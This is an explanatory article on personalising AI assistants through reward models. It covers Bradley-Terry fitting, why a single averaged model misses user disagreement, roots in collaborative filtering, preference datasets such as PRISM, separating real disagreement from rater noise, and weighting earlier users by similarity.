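# Personalising AI assistants by weighting reward models according to user similarity

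## Reward models, and why one model does not fit every user

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program that generates text in response to a prompt. Personalising the assistant means adapting its replies to each user. For example, someone who wants only the command to type should get a shorter reply than someone who also wants to know why it works. One family of methods does this with reward models. A reward model is a second program that scores a possible reply to a prompt, with a higher score meaning that people are more likely to prefer that reply. If the reward model fits a particular user, the assistant can favour the replies that user would choose. Few people give enough feedback to train such a model from scratch, so these methods also use feedback from other users. Some weight earlier users by how closely their choices match the current user's, and others train a few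 reward models on everyone's feedback and give each user their own weights over them.

### Training from comparisons

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements. They then fine-tune an existing language model, adjusting it so that its replies earn higher rewards. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the judgements directly. Users usually give their judgements by choosing between two replies to the same prompt. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that people often cannot explain why they like one answer better, even though they can pick it.

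Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers reply y to reply y' depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))

Here x is the prompt, r(x,y) is the reward of reply y to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive difference gives nearly 1, and a large negative one gives nearly 0.

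Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the reward model gives 2.0 to a short list of steps and 0.8 to a long explanation of the chemistry. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77% of choices will go to the short list. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed choice, which is 0.26 if the user took the short list and 1.46 if the user took the long explanation. A surprising choice moves the parameters more than an expected one, because the pull on the reward difference is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the observed choice, here 0.23 towards the short list or 0.77 towards the long explanation.

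The reward model must also score replies that nobody has compared before. To do this, it uses an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts that have similar properties. The layers of a language model compute the embedding from the prompt and reply, and a final layer turns it into a single reward. In the arrangement that needs the least computation of those *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes, developers take an existing reward model, freeze everything up to the embedding, and train only the final layer.

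To check the result, researchers set some comparisons aside before fitting and measure the share that the model predicts correctly, called held-out accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, since every comparison has two possible outcomes. The meaning of a respectable score depends on whose comparisons the researchers set aside. They may come from users whose other choices went into training, or from new users, who gave no feedback when the shared parts of the model were trained and from whom only a few comparisons are available. Barreto and colleagues treat accuracy for new users as the measure that matters, because an assistant in use keeps gaining users who never rated anything for its developers.

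### What an average reward model loses

The Bradley–Terry formula above has no term for the user. If developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one set of rewards to them, they get an average reward model. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), this fit treats disagreement as noise around a ranking that everyone shares.

Barreto and colleagues illustrate the drawback of treating all users alike with a subjective question to which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Developers who do not distinguish between users can always give the more popular answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. The second policy sounds fairer but pleases slightly fewer people on average (0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02%, against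 51%). Giving each user their preferred answer would please all of them.

The fitted rewards do not show that users disagree. If 51 of 100 choices favour one reply and 49 favour the other, the model fits a probability of 0.51 for the first reply, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.04. The two replies therefore get almost the same reward, whether every user has a firm preference or nobody cares. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example with two users, one who wants a formal reply and one who wants a casual reply. The shared reward is about equal for both replies and satisfies neither user.

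Most disagreements are less clean than this, since people are not perfectly consistent. Let z be one user's probability of preferring the first of two replies, and let E stand for the average over users. Barreto and colleagues compare two versions of a game. In the first, the player picks a reply and only then learns which user will receive it; the best strategy is to pick whichever reply is more popular overall, and it succeeds with probability max(E[z], 1−E[z]). In the second version the player learns who the user is before picking, and succeeds on average with probability E[max(z, 1−z)]. The second player never does worse:

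E[max(z, 1−z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1−E[z])

If one user prefers the first reply with probability z = 0.9 and another with z = 0.2, the average is 0.55. A player who does not know which user is coming therefore picks the first reply and succeeds 55% of the time. A player who knows gives the first user the first reply (0.9) and the second user the second reply (0.8), and succeeds 85% of the time. These are also the best held-out accuracies anyone could reach on this pair of replies, without and with knowledge of the user. The higher figure is still well below 100% because the users' own choices are inconsistent.

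Personalisation does not always improve on the average reward model. With z = 0.9 and z = 0.6, both sides of the inequality equal 0.75, because both users lean towards the first reply and the average model already picks it. Personalisation helps only when users fall on opposite sides of 0.5, not when they differ only in how strongly they prefer the same reply. For many pairs, such as a correct, clear reply and a wrong one, users agree on which is better, and an average reward model serves everyone.

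The inequality also assumes that the player knows each user's z. A real system has to estimate it, and a bad estimate can do worse than no personalisation. A model that swapped the two users in the first example would give each the wrong reply and succeed 15% of the time, against 55% for the average. According to Barreto and colleagues' theoretical analysis, when all users have the same preferences, a reward model with user-specific parts cannot improve on the best shared one and will generally need more comparisons to do as well.

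A model can match the figures for a whole population while confusing the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case with two groups of equal size, where members of the first choose an option with probability 0.8 and members of the second with probability 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities is badly wrong about both groups, yet it matches the overall figure of 0.5 exactly. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility, not an observation, but it is reason enough to score a personalised model user by user.

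The practical effect of averaging is harder to estimate. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of replies of equal general quality, where only one reply meets a particular user's needs, and reports that the best current models have significant difficulty with this. This is good evidence of a weakness, but the test deliberately excludes differences in general quality, which an average reward model is good at detecting. It therefore cannot show how often the weakness matters in ordinary use.

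### Why not train a separate model for each person

The obvious remedy is to fit the same formula to each user's comparisons separately. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) describes this approach, which repeats the standard fitting procedure for every user and produces a bank of reward models, one per person. The difficulty is getting enough comparisons from each user.

Barreto and colleagues trained their shared model on a version of UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, with 60,829 training examples. They assumed each new user would supply about 10 to 30 comparisons. At 30 each, it would take about two thousand users to match the training set. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated users 8 or 16 comparisons, to imitate a service with many users and little feedback from each. People who have not been asked to give ratings may supply even fewer. *How Many Repeated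 Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* cites a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

A comparison is a choice between two options, so twenty comparisons give at most as much information as twenty yes-or-no answers. An embedding commonly has a thousand numbers or more, and a final layer that turns it into a reward has one adjustable parameter for each. Many different settings of those parameters would reproduce all twenty choices but disagree about the twenty-first. Park and colleagues describe the dilemma as a tradeoff between bias and variance. A single model for everybody is biased because it is wrong about anyone who departs from the average, while a separate model for each person has high variance because its parameters depend too much on chance variation in a few choices.

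Using data from other users is a compromise between the two. Thousands of earlier comparisons can establish which differences between replies people care about, such as length or formality, and the new user's few comparisons then only have to establish this person's preference on each. That may mean estimating five or ten numbers instead of a thousand. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) claim in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that five comparisons from a new user are enough for their model to beat a standard reward model. However, the saving depends on the new user's tastes resembling those of an earlier user or some blend of earlier users. A person who cares about a quality that no earlier user cared about gains little from the earlier data.

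### The origin in recommender systems

The idea is older than language models. Decades ago, designers of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to customers, faced the same shortage of feedback. They addressed it with collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded tastes of others.

In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) built an early example for Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that carried far more messages than anyone could read. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. A server measured how closely each pair of readers had agreed in the past and predicted a reader's rating of a new article from other people's ratings, giving more weight to people who had agreed with that reader. They proposed testing such methods by deleting known ratings and trying to predict them, which is now called held-out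 testing. They noted that two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so their servers kept the ratings for each discussion group separate.

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the two main branches the field had by then. Neighbourhood methods, like that of GroupLens, predict ratings directly from similar users or similar items. Latent factor models describe each film and each user with equally long lists of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and predict a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The fitting procedure extracts the factors from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to choose them in advance. In the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, the factor models beat the classic neighbourhood methods. Both branches struggle with new users who have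 rated almost nothing, which is known as the "cold start" problem.

Koren and colleagues also warn that much of the variation in ratings has little to do with individual taste. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe rates everything 0.3 below average, then the first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 stars, without any information about what kind of film he likes. Comparing replies removes the effect of Joe's severity, because it lowers both scores by the same amount and cancels out of the difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. Comparisons still reflect differences in quality that nearly all users agree on.

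These methods were hard to apply directly to assistants because an assistant writes a new reply nearly every time, whereas a film catalogue is a fixed list and many customers watch the same film. Bose and colleagues count the possible texts as the number of word pieces in the model's vocabulary (32,000 to 128,000) raised to the power of the text's maximum length, which is far too many for a table with a column for every reply. Embeddings solve this problem because a reward model can compute a reply's factors from its text, even if no one has ever rated it.

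Developers can personalise reward models in four broad ways, though actual systems often mix them. They can predict a new user's preferences from earlier users' choices, giving the most weight to people whose choices agree most with the new user's. They can combine a few shared reward models in different proportions for each user; *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several recent methods that rely on a small shared structure of this general kind. They can match each user to the group, or mixture of groups, that fits best, and score replies by its typical preferences. Or they can build a personal model for each user, which may be a full reward model but is more often a small set of added parameters or a written profile.

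## Collecting feedback that shows how users differ

All four approaches need data that let developers tell one person's choices from another's. Much of the feedback gathered for ordinary reward models lacks this information. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that HH, a public set of comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 people but does not record who made which. Barreto and colleagues ask only that developers attach a rater identifier that does not reveal who the person is to each comparison. They consider this a small demand because whoever collects the comparisons already has the information. The identifier has to stay the same from one session to the next, or one person's choices will look like those of several people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment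 Dataset*, gave participants pseudonymous identifiers but still warn of a privacy risk, because people discuss sensitive matters with an assistant.

### Prompts and replies that divide people

The prompts must be ones for which people could prefer different answers. Kirk and colleagues contrast asking for the capital of France with asking whether abortion is wrong. Nearly everyone will choose the same answer about the capital, so that choice doesn't help distinguish one user from another.

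The replies that users compare must also differ. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the language model only writes secular replies, users' choices can't show which kind they prefer. To find out how common this problem is, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four replies to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express contrasting or balanced values. Preferences varied widely within every country. Yet when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their replies nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of the human preferences.

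Candidate replies are usually drawn independently from one model, but four replies drawn this way included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Models fine-tuned on the independently drawn replies to favour a particular set of values beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied replies won roughly 70–90% of the time. A language model both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from each kind of data but doesn't measure how satisfied people would be. Deliberately varied replies may also exaggerate how often users would disagree about the replies an assistant normally writes.

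Some comparisons should go to many people. Otherwise, two users whose choices look different may simply have seen different replies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of this practice, in which five people answered each question in a 5% subset so that the researchers could estimate agreement.

### Many raters or many comparisons from each

With a fixed budget, developers can ask many people a few questions or a few people many. Barreto and colleagues analyse the choice by bounding the gap between a model's average loss on the training comparisons and its expected loss over the whole population of users. The loss is the penalty from the Bradley–Terry fit, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For m raters who each make n comparisons, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

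(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance of the loss across one user's comparisons, averaged over users, and B is the variance of users' average losses. Asking each person more questions (increasing n) reduces W/n but not B, so the bound levels off above zero. Recruiting more people (increasing m) reduces the effect of both. For large m, the bound is close to √(2g(W/n + B)/m), so halving it takes about four times as many people.

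The table works this out for invented but plausible values, W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person, though Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always feasible. In their experiments with simulated raters, accuracy for 500 new users rose with the number of raters in training. The formula covers a single model chosen in advance. A companion result, for the model that best fits the training data, depends on m and n in the same way but adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models to choose from. Both results assume the raters are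 a random sample of the people the assistant will serve, but paid crowdworkers are rarely such a sample.

However, one comparison per person is too few to estimate that person's weights and then test them on other choices by the same person. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the model to a new user, and further ones helped only slightly. Testing the adapted model takes more comparisons. If its true accuracy for a user is 70%, an estimate from 20 held-out comparisons has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and one from 100 has a standard error of about 5. A gain of two or three points from personalisation would be too small to detect for any one user, although it might show in an average over hundreds. A reasonable compromise is to collect a few comparisons from as many people as possible, for the shared parts of the model, and a hundred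 or more from a smaller group.

Recruiting more people helps little if they all want the same things. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* gives a condition for how much users must differ when each user's reward is a weighted sum of component reward models and the system has to learn the components and weights together. Roughly, the condition rules out any error in the components that could change a recommended reply while barely changing any user's rewards.

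Suppose the components are brevity and formality, and every user weights them equally, though some care about both more than others do. A mistake that adds a point to a reply's brevity score and takes a point off its formality score cancels out in everyone's reward, so no number of comparisons will reveal it. Adding one user who likes formality and dislikes brevity is enough to reveal it. The simplest way to meet the condition is to include as many users with linearly independent weight vectors as there are components.

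The theorems concern regret, the total reward users lose when the system picks replies other than their best ones. User diversity is both sufficient and necessary for regret to stay below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If the diversity condition holds, regret stays below that limit even if the system always acts on its current best estimate. Otherwise, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

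The claim of necessity deserves some caution. The theorems also assume that every user's best reply beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. Under that assumption, two models whose scores nearly match for all users would have to recommend the same replies, so it is hard to see how the condition could fail while the other assumptions hold. The theorem about learning from comparisons already collected does not use the condition. The simulations cover only diverse users, and the guarantees apply to a fixed set of users, not to newcomers. The practical advice to recruit people who are likely to differ, not just more people, still holds because the brevity and formality example does not depend on the theorems.

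### PRISM, Community Alignment and Reddit TL;DR

Researchers have tested many of these methods on three public datasets of real people's choices: PRISM (Kirk and colleagues), Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues), and the Reddit TL;DR comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project on summarising Reddit posts. Other datasets, such as PersonalLLM, use simulated users. The table's figures for Reddit TL;DR come from *One Adapts to Any* by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), who left out anyone with fewer than 50 comparisons.

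| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, from five countries | 40 paid labellers |
| Task | rate replies to one's own prompts | choose the best of four replies | choose the better of two summaries |
| Typical amount per person | 19 sets of replies | 67 choices | about 3,750 comparisons |
| Several people judge the same prompt | not by design | at least 10 people on 2,582 prompts | on part of the data |

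Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a crowdwork platform, in late 2023. Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Each then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of the study's 21 language models replied to the opening prompt, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest, which gave two replies at each later turn.

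The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100. Researchers turn these scores into comparisons by treating the higher-rated reply as the chosen one. Kirk and colleagues concede that using a slider takes more effort than making a plain choice and adds noise. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports similar problems with ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as training went on. About 99% of PRISM's comparisons are in English, and its sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. The PRISM researchers also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so the data reveal little about who likes long answers.

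PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the prompts overlap only by chance. But Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people all asked whether God exists. People still disagreed about the replies within such clusters.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues hired people through a data-labelling company, gave them prepared prompts and also let them write their own. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose from four replies, three of which came from a model told to vary them. Each such choice yields three comparisons, the winner against each loser, while a choice between two replies yields one. Two-thirds of the choices are in languages other than English, and 44% come with a written reason. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues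 (2026) selected English-language users from Community Alignment with at least 50 comparisons, and had a median of 225 for each. In PRISM, they had a median of 15 per person to test on. They found no reliable gain from personal weights in either dataset.

Reddit TL;DR is at the opposite extreme, with thousands of comparisons from each of a few dozen people. That is enough to measure one person's accuracy precisely. But Cai and colleagues set aside half of the labellers as new users, which left only 20 to train the shared parts. By the argument about raters above, 20 people are a weak basis for predictions about everyone else. The original researchers were also looking for competent summaries rather than differences in taste, and they judged labellers by how often the labellers agreed with them.

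### Telling disagreement from noise

When two people choose differently, they may want different things, or one of them may have misread a reply or picked at random. Raw agreement is a poor guide because two people who choose by coin toss will agree on about half of all comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, a common agreement coefficient, corrects for this. It is 1 − D/C, where D is the observed disagreement and C is the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

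For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender on five-point scales. For toxicity, agreement between raters (alpha) was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group they examined, such as conservatives, liberals, women and men. People in the same group therefore rated toxicity differently, but alpha alone cannot show whether they held different standards or applied the same standard carelessly.

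Asking the same people twice helps to separate real disagreement from random choice. Suppose a hundred users compare replies A and B on Monday and again on Friday, having forgotten their first answers. In a divided population, 50 users prefer A and 50 prefer B, and each picks their favourite 90% of the time. In an indifferent population, everyone picks at random. In both populations, choices split about evenly and two different users agree about half the time, so alpha is about 0. But a user in the divided population gives the same answer on both days with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, compared with 50% in the indifferent population. The more users' agreement with themselves exceeds their agreement with each other, the more of their disagreement is real.

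Few datasets allow this check, because collectors seldom ask anyone the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one direct measurement, for replies that draw on what an assistant remembers about the user. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same reply as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is at least ten percentage points, but even at the top of that range, participants would have changed their answers fairly often.

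Self-agreement of 68% also limits how accurate any personal model could be on such comparisons. If people pick their favourite equally reliably on every pair, they do so 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and a perfect model of each person would reach 80% held-out accuracy. If they are instead certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the best possible accuracy is 68%. The study's participants were probably somewhere in between, since choices they had marked "slightly better" were much less stable than those marked "much better". The researchers tested models only on the "much better" choices, which removes noise but may also discard real, mild preferences.

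Other evidence on repeated judgements is more limited. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes PRISM participants who scored the same reply to the same prompt twice. One scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second. The analysis starts from cases already known to be inconsistent, so it does not show how common they are. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person re-rated images after six months and reached a weighted kappa of 0.54 (a coefficient like alpha that penalises large disagreements more than small ones). The changes seemed to come from the person getting better at noticing errors in how the images represented people. If so, some of the apparent noise over six months is a change in the person's standards, and old comparisons would mislead a personal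 model even if the user had made each one carefully.

When no labeller has answered the same question twice, pooling answers from several labellers gives a rougher test for random error, because independent slips tend to cancel out. In the Reddit TL;DR project, single labellers agreed with the researchers on 72% of shared comparisons, and the majority choice of three labellers agreed on 77%. If each labeller had been equally likely to disagree with the researchers on every comparison, independently of the other labellers, the majority would have agreed about 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that labellers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, either because those were hard or because the labellers shared a view that the researchers did not. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% of those they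 had discussed. Much of their disagreement must have come from noticing different things in the summaries, although some researchers may simply have given way.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read as they compared pairs of replies. Those who went back and forth between the replies at least twice disagreed with others more often, which suggests indecision, while re-reading was more common among those who agreed. An interface that logs this reading behaviour could flag doubtful comparisons without asking anyone the same question twice, though a person torn between two good replies may also go back and forth.

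## Weighting earlier users by how similar they are

Once every comparison carries a rater identifier, developers can predict a new user's preferences from those of earlier users who made similar choices. They start by representing each user in a form that allows comparison, such as a list of answers or a vector (a list of numbers), and measure how similar the new user is to each earlier one. They then turn the similarities into weights, either by keeping only the most similar people, called neighbours, or by giving everyone some weight. Finally, they combine the earlier users' judgements of a new reply according to those weights. If each earlier user v has a reward model r_v, the estimate for the new user u is

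r_u(x,y) = Σ_v s(u,v) · r_v(x,y), with Σ_v s(u,v) = 1

Here s(u,v) is the weight that earlier user v gets for new user u. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the plain average of the earlier users' rewards, so there is no personalisation. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the new user gets that earlier user's reward model.

The reward models need a common scale for this to work. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people who choose consistently get larger reward differences than people who choose erratically, so they count for more than their weights suggest. Suppose an earlier user with weight 0.3 has a reward difference of +5 between two replies and another with weight 0.7 has a difference of −1. The weighted difference is +0.8, which favours the first reply. But if developers convert each difference to a probability before averaging, the first reply has a 0.49 probability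 of being preferred, which slightly favours the second. Averaging rewards makes sense for a new user whose tastes are a blend of other people's, while averaging probabilities makes sense if the new user has the same tastes as one of the earlier users and the weights express how likely each match is.

Few earlier users have made enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own. Working systems therefore often replace r_v with something that needs less data, such as the user's recorded choices on similar pairs of replies, or a language model that scores the new reply given the user's feedback.

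### Shared answers, cosine and Bayesian updating

The simplest measure of similarity is the share of common comparisons on which two people chose the same reply. But users who write their own prompts, as in PRISM, rarely judge the same pairs, and if two people have no comparisons in common, the measure can't detect any tastes they share. Methods that link users through a graph, like that of Choi and colleagues, avoid this problem by following indirect connections through other users.

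Small overlaps also produce false matches. If 1,000 earlier users chose between replies by coin toss, about 125 of them would match a new user's first three answers by luck, and about four would match the first eight. Designers of recommender systems therefore often discount a similarity based on few shared items. One simple way is to add five imaginary agreements and five imaginary disagreements to each earlier user's count. An earlier user who agrees with the new user on 3 out of 3 comparisons scores 8/13, or 0.62, while one who agrees on 45 out of 60 scores 50/70, or 0.71.

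Vectors remove the need for shared comparisons. For each of a user's comparisons, developers can subtract the embedding of the rejected reply from that of the chosen one, then average the results. The average vector points towards the qualities that the user tends to choose. The similarity of two users with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a,b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

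Suppose the embedding had only two entries, one for brevity and one for formality, and the new user's vector were (0.6, −0.2), which indicates a taste for short, informal replies. An earlier user with the vector (0.3, −0.1) has a cosine of 1 with the new user, while one with the vector (−0.2, 0.6) has a cosine of −0.6. One weakness of the cosine is that it ignores the lengths of the vectors. The new user's vector is twice as long as the first earlier user's, which may mean that the new user chooses brevity more consistently. The cosine also counts every entry, and many entries in real embeddings have nothing to do with preference.

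Bayesian updating weights each earlier user by how likely that person would have been to give the new user's answers. Everyone usually starts with the same weight. After each answer, developers multiply each person's weight by the probability that they would have given that answer, then rescale the weights to add up to 1:

new s(u,v) = s(u,v) · P(answer | v) / Σ_w s(u,w) · P(answer | w)

The denominator sums over all earlier users w. If v has a reward model, the probability comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, a reward difference of 2.2 in favour of the new user's choice gives a probability of 0.9.

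The table shows how this works for three earlier users, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a new user who has answered two questions. The last row gives their reward differences on a new pair of replies, where a positive number favours reply A and a negative number favours reply B.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the new user's first answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
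| Weight after one answer | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the new user's second answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weight after two answers | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Reward difference on the new pair | −1 | +2 | +1 |

With equal weights, the average difference is (−1 + 2 + 1)/3, or +0.67, so the system would choose reply A. After one answer from the new user, the weighted difference is +0.29, which still favours reply A. After two answers, it is 0.72 × (−1) + 0.18 × 2 + 0.10 × 1, or −0.26, so the system would choose reply B. Ana's preference for B outweighs the other two users' preference for A because the new user has answered much as she would have.

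*Collaborative Filtering by Personality Diagnosis* (Pennock, Horvitz and colleagues, 2013; first published in 2000) describes an early version of this method. The method treats a new user as a copy of some earlier user, with random error added to the ratings, because the same person may rate a film differently depending on their mood or what else they have just rated. The paper compares it with cosine similarity and correlation, using 0-to-5 ratings of 1,623 films by 5,000 earlier users and 4,119 test users. The table gives the average error in predicting the test users' other ratings.

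| Ratings known for each test user | Bayesian updating | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.040 | 1.114 | 1.296 |
| 5 | 1.016 | 1.073 | 1.145 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 1.029 | 1.069 |
| All but one | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Bayesian updating had the lowest error throughout, and its lead was largest when the system had the fewest ratings from the user. A correlation computed from only two ratings is a poor measure of similarity because it is always +1 or −1 (unless one person gave both items the same rating). When the system had all but one of a user's ratings, the differences between the methods were small enough to be due to chance.

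It is less certain which of the other two methods, correlation or cosine, works better. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (2013) found in their 1998 analysis, *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, that correlation beat cosine under a wide range of conditions. Pennock's team got much better results for cosine on the same film data than Breese's team had, and could not explain the discrepancy. All these results are for star ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons between replies.

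*Preference-based Graphic Models for Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns that Bayesian updating may work poorly when earlier users have rated only a few items, because each person then serves as an unreliable model. Bayesian updating can also become overconfident, since it assumes that the new user has exactly the same tastes as someone in the database. Suppose one earlier user's model gives each of the new user's answers a probability of 0.7, and another's gives each a probability of 0.6. After eight answers, the closer match has 3.4 times as much weight. After 100 answers, it has about five million times as much, although neither person is a very good match.

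One remedy is to flatten the weights, for example by taking the square root of each and rescaling them to add up to 1. In the example above, Ana, Ben and Chloe would then have weights of 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20. The weighted difference would be +0.20, so the system would go back to choosing reply A. After only two answers, the choice of reply can depend as much on a technical setting like this as on what the user said.

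### How many neighbours to use

Cosines don't add up to 1 and can be negative, so developers have to convert them into weights. A common method is to divide each cosine by a number called the temperature, raise e to the result, and divide by the total for all users. With cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. With a temperature of 0.1, they are 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0. Developers can instead keep a fixed number of neighbours and ignore everyone else. With either method, a few close neighbours resemble the user more than a larger group would, but their individual quirks and errors affect the result more.

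Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested different numbers of neighbours, or similar users, in *P-GenRM*, a reward model that reads a user's past choices, writes a description of the user's preferences with a set of scoring criteria, and scores each reply against them. It can do this several times and average the scores, which reduces the effect of any one poor description. It can also score the reply using the neighbours' histories. The final score adds the average score from the user's own history to the average score from the neighbours' histories, so the neighbours as a group count as much as the user.

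The table shows accuracy on comparisons from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of different language models. Earlier researchers had filtered both sets to keep the comparisons where personal preferences were most likely to matter.

| Scores averaged for each reply | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the user's own history | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 from the user's own history | 73.9% | 66.7% |
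| 32 from the user's own history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the user's own history and 8 from neighbours | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 from the user's own history and 16 from neighbours | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from neighbours only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding eight neighbours to sixteen of the user's own scores raised accuracy by 2.0 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.4 on PRISM. Adding sixteen more scores from the user's own history instead did almost as well. The difference was 0.3 to 0.4 points, well within the standard errors of about 1.7 and 0.7. Using neighbours saved some computation (24 scores instead of 32), but the results don't show that they supplied anything the user's own history lacked.

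Without the user's own history, accuracy was much lower. It fell below that of an ordinary reward model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on everyone's comparisons, which reached 67.2% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM. The shortfall was 0.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 5.6 on PRISM. Going from eight neighbours to sixteen lowered accuracy more than leaving the neighbours out. Because the neighbours' scores are averaged, doubling their number doesn't increase their total influence but only brings in people who resemble the user less. A fall of more than three points is surprisingly large for such a change, so the best number of neighbours may be quite different for another dataset.

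### Finding similar users in PersonalLLM

These tests were limited to the users in existing datasets. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, simulated a much larger population. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, had eight strong language models reply to each, and scored every reply with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's reward for a reply is the weighted sum of its ten scores.

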